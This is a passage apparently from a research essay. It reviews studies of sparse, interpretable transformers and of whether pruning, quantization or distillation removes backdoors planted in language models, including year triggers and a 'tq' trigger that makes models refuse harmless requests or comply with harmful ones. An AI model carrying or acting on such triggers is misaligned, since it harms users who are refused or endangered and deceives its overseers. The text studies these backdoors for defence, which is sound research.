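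Researchers have already trained networks under extreme pressure to use few connections. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI, November 2025) describes transformers in which almost every weight is zero. After each training step, the researchers kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the others to zero. They gradually lowered the fraction they kept, from all the weights at first to about one in a thousand in the sparsest models. They also allowed only about a quarter of the internal values to be nonzero at a time.

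They wanted to make the models easier to understand. They trained them on Python code and wrote 20 small tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a program. For each task, they looked for the smallest part of the model that could do it. An algorithm learned which nodes to keep by balancing errors on the task against the number of nodes, and it froze all the others at their average values. In a sparse model, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well.

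One task was to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. Its circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One node detects a quotation mark, another distinguishes single marks from double ones, and an attention head (a part that copies information between positions in the text) carries the result to the end of the string. Across the tasks, the models still performed well when the researchers froze everything outside the circuit, but performed badly when the researchers removed only the circuit.

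Freezing a node at its average is much like replacing a constant gate with a fixed wire. Anything that keeps the same value throughout a task can therefore drop out of the pruned circuit without affecting the result, but it remains in the model. We can't tell from a clean circuit for closing strings whether there is a dormant check elsewhere in the network. Even the four main components of that circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the model, and the task uses only nine of them.

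These models may also have an advantage over minimal circuits, which save gates by giving each gate several jobs. The deletion argument fails at these shared gates. Gao and colleagues found that making a model wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed made it both more capable and easier to understand. Each neuron then has fewer connections, and the model has room to keep different jobs separate. If shared gates can conceal deceptive circuits, pressure toward few connections per neuron looks more promising than pressure toward few neurons.

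Small circuits can still generalize badly. Another circuit, with seven nodes and four connections, decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It detects opening brackets and averages the result over all the text so far, so the average falls as the list gets longer. The circuit was small enough for Gao and colleagues to find this flaw by reading it. They predicted that the full model would close long nested lists with too few brackets, and it did.

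At a fixed total size, models with fewer nonzero weights were worse at predicting code. The researchers also had trouble keeping models understandable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They describe sparse models as extremely inefficient to train and run, and unlikely ever to match the leading models. They have also begun training sparse models to match the internal values of existing ordinary models, so that people could study the ordinary models through their sparse counterparts.

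### Compressing a model with a planted behavior

Developers routinely shrink trained models by pruning them (removing weights or larger parts), quantizing them (storing each weight with fewer bits), or distilling them (training a smaller "student" on the outputs of a larger "teacher"). Researchers have tested whether these methods remove a backdoor, a behavior that someone deliberately trains into a model and that appears only when the input contains a trigger. "Sleeper Agents" (Hubinger et al., 2024) had shown that backdoors can survive safety training.

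The results for language models are inconsistent. *BackdoorLLM* (2024) and *CROW* (2024) both report tests on Llama-2-7B-Chat, a model with seven billion weights, using five kinds of backdoor that make it refuse harmless requests. They report the same success rates before compression but very different results afterward.

| Average rate of triggered refusals | Before compression | After quantization | After pruning |
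|---|---|---|---|
| *BackdoorLLM* | 84% | 82% | 27% |
| *CROW* | 84% | 40% | 63% |

*BackdoorLLM* reports that pruning removes most of the behavior and quantization hardly any, while *CROW* reports that quantization works better. The details of the compression evidently matter a great deal. Pruning also damaged the model in *BackdoorLLM*, raising its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from 7.7 to 11.9.

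One of the five backdoors follows the design in "Sleeper Agents" and uses a year as its trigger. In *BackdoorLLM*, its success rate fell from 55% to 43% after quantization and to 3.5% after pruning. But when *CROW* tested the same kind of backdoor on another model, Mistral-7B, quantization raised the rate from 58% to 94%.

Backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests were harder to remove. *BackdoorLLM* reports that these attacks had success rates of 83% after quantization and 86% after pruning. Its table of defenses gives 96% before compression, but the figures behind that average are identical to its results for a different task. Its main results for harmful requests average 84%, so compression probably had almost no effect.

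Backdoors in image classifiers survived quantization even more reliably. Pandey and Ye (2025) found in *Quantization Blindspots* that their backdoors still worked more than 99% of the time with 8-bit weights and more than 90% of the time with 4-bit weights.

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested the idea that a backdoor occupies a small part of a network while general ability is spread throughout it, in which case pruning should remove the backdoor first. They tried five pruning methods on language models with backdoors. For backdoors that switch off refusals, removing half of the attention heads lowered the backdoor's success rate from about 21% to 10%, and removing half of another kind of layer lowered it to 7%. The models kept about 75% of their score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

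That comparison makes the difference look larger than it is. MMLU questions have four options, so a model that guesses gets 25%. The score fell from about 58% to 44%, so the models kept a little under 60% of their advantage over guessing, compared with between a third and a half of the backdoor. For backdoors that make a model's answers negative in tone, the success rate fell from 46% to 26%, so these backdoors faded at about the same rate as general ability.

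When Hughes and colleagues removed 90% of the network, the rate of negative answers rose to between 61% and 81%, but the models scored no better than chance on MMLU. Another language model rated the tone, and the text it rated may have been badly damaged. To tell whether the backdoor had grown stronger, we would need the rate of negative answers from the same pruned models without the trigger.

Pruning can also damage behaviors that developers want to keep. Sumanathilaka (2026) found in *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models* that pruning can disable the circuit for a behavior or reverse its effect, and that standard checks can miss both. Perplexity may even rank a model with a reversed circuit as the less damaged one. A developer who prunes a model to remove a backdoor would therefore have to test the model's safeguards directly.

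### What students learn from a teacher with a backdoor

Distillation is the method most like selecting a small system for its performance on a set of inputs, because the student only has to match the teacher on the prompts developers choose. De Muri, Vero and colleagues found in *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (2025) that earlier kinds of backdoor mostly do not pass from teacher to student, but they also designed a kind that does.

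Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited or Learned?*, looked more closely at where a student's backdoor comes from. They trained teachers with three or four billion weights to refuse any request containing the string "tq", then distilled them into students with between half a billion and one billion weights. When none of the students' training prompts contained "tq", the students did not inherit the backdoor. Adding "tq" to a request made them no more likely to refuse than adding other two-letter strings did.

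The researchers then added "tq" to 150 of the 3,000 prompts, either at the end or at a random place.

| Model family | Place of "tq" | Teacher refuses on "tq" | Student refuses on "tq" | Student refuses on other strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | End | 100% | 95% | 44% |
| Qwen | Random | 96% | 16% | 19% |
| Llama | End | 100% | 97% | 6% |
| Llama | Random | 100% | 47% | 28% |
| Gemma | End | 100% | 97% | 17% |
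| Gemma | Random | 100% | 79% | 26% |

Most students learned the backdoor when the trigger was always at the end, but much of this learning did not depend on the teacher. Sumit and colleagues also trained students on the same prompts, this time with answers written by people and the fixed refusal for the 150 prompts containing "tq". With the trigger at the end, the Llama and Gemma students learned the backdoor almost as well from this data, and only the Qwen student, the smallest, needed the teacher.

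The position of the trigger shows the influence of the data even more clearly. The Gemma teachers that had learned to refuse requests ending in "tq" also refused 44% to 89% of requests with "tq" in the middle. Their students refused only 10% to 14% of those. The students had learned the behavior in the data, but not most of the teachers' tendency to refuse when "tq" was in the middle.

This resembles the deletion argument, because a behavior that never appears in training doesn't reach the smaller model. But size may have nothing to do with it, since each student started as a clean model and had no examples from which to learn the backdoor. A student as large as the teacher might not have learned it either. Sumit and colleagues point to earlier evidence that students can pick up a teacher's traits even from unrelated outputs if both start from the same base model, but their own students and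 teacher did not. Isolating the effect of size would require distilling the same teacher into otherwise similar students of many sizes.

### Removing a behavior is not the same as never producing it

These results are weak evidence about minimal circuits. Most of the triggers are fixed words or phrases, and the planted behaviors don't require the model to reason about why it should perform well. The backdoor is also part of the original training task. If 10% of the training examples contain "tq" and reward a refusal, even the smallest circuit for that task has to detect "tq". Compression removes the detector only if the new criterion no longer requires it.

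The common compression methods don't search for the smallest circuit either. Magnitude pruning removes the smallest weights, whether or not the model's performance depends on them. Quantization reduces the computation in each multiplication but keeps the connections, so a separate detector can remain. A backdoor that survives these methods has therefore not been tested against selection for minimal size.

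Suppose that someone found a compression method that removed every planted backdoor. It still wouldn't follow that selecting for small size never produces such behavior. The earlier example with two input bits that are never both 1 shows why. Suppose we plant a bad response to the unseen input by building the circuit

(x1 OR x2) AND NOT (x1 AND x2).

The part that computes x1 AND x2 is always 0 on the support. Compression can delete it and leave a single OR gate, which gives the right answer on the unseen input too. But a new search for the smallest circuit could just as well return a single XOR gate, which gives the bad response that we planted and then removed. Compression starts from one circuit and cuts parts out of it, whereas selection for size compares every circuit that does the task, including those that combine the bad behavior with useful work.

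Planted behaviors may also be unusually easy to remove, because a short round of extra training adds them to a finished model. The policies in Hubinger's argument would be much harder to remove, since they have no weights of their own and the model builds them from its input each time it runs.

To get closer to Christiano's question, researchers would train many networks of different sizes from scratch, without planting deceptive behavior, on tasks where deception could help. They would then count how often it appeared at each size. They would need a way to recognize deception without knowing the trigger in advance.
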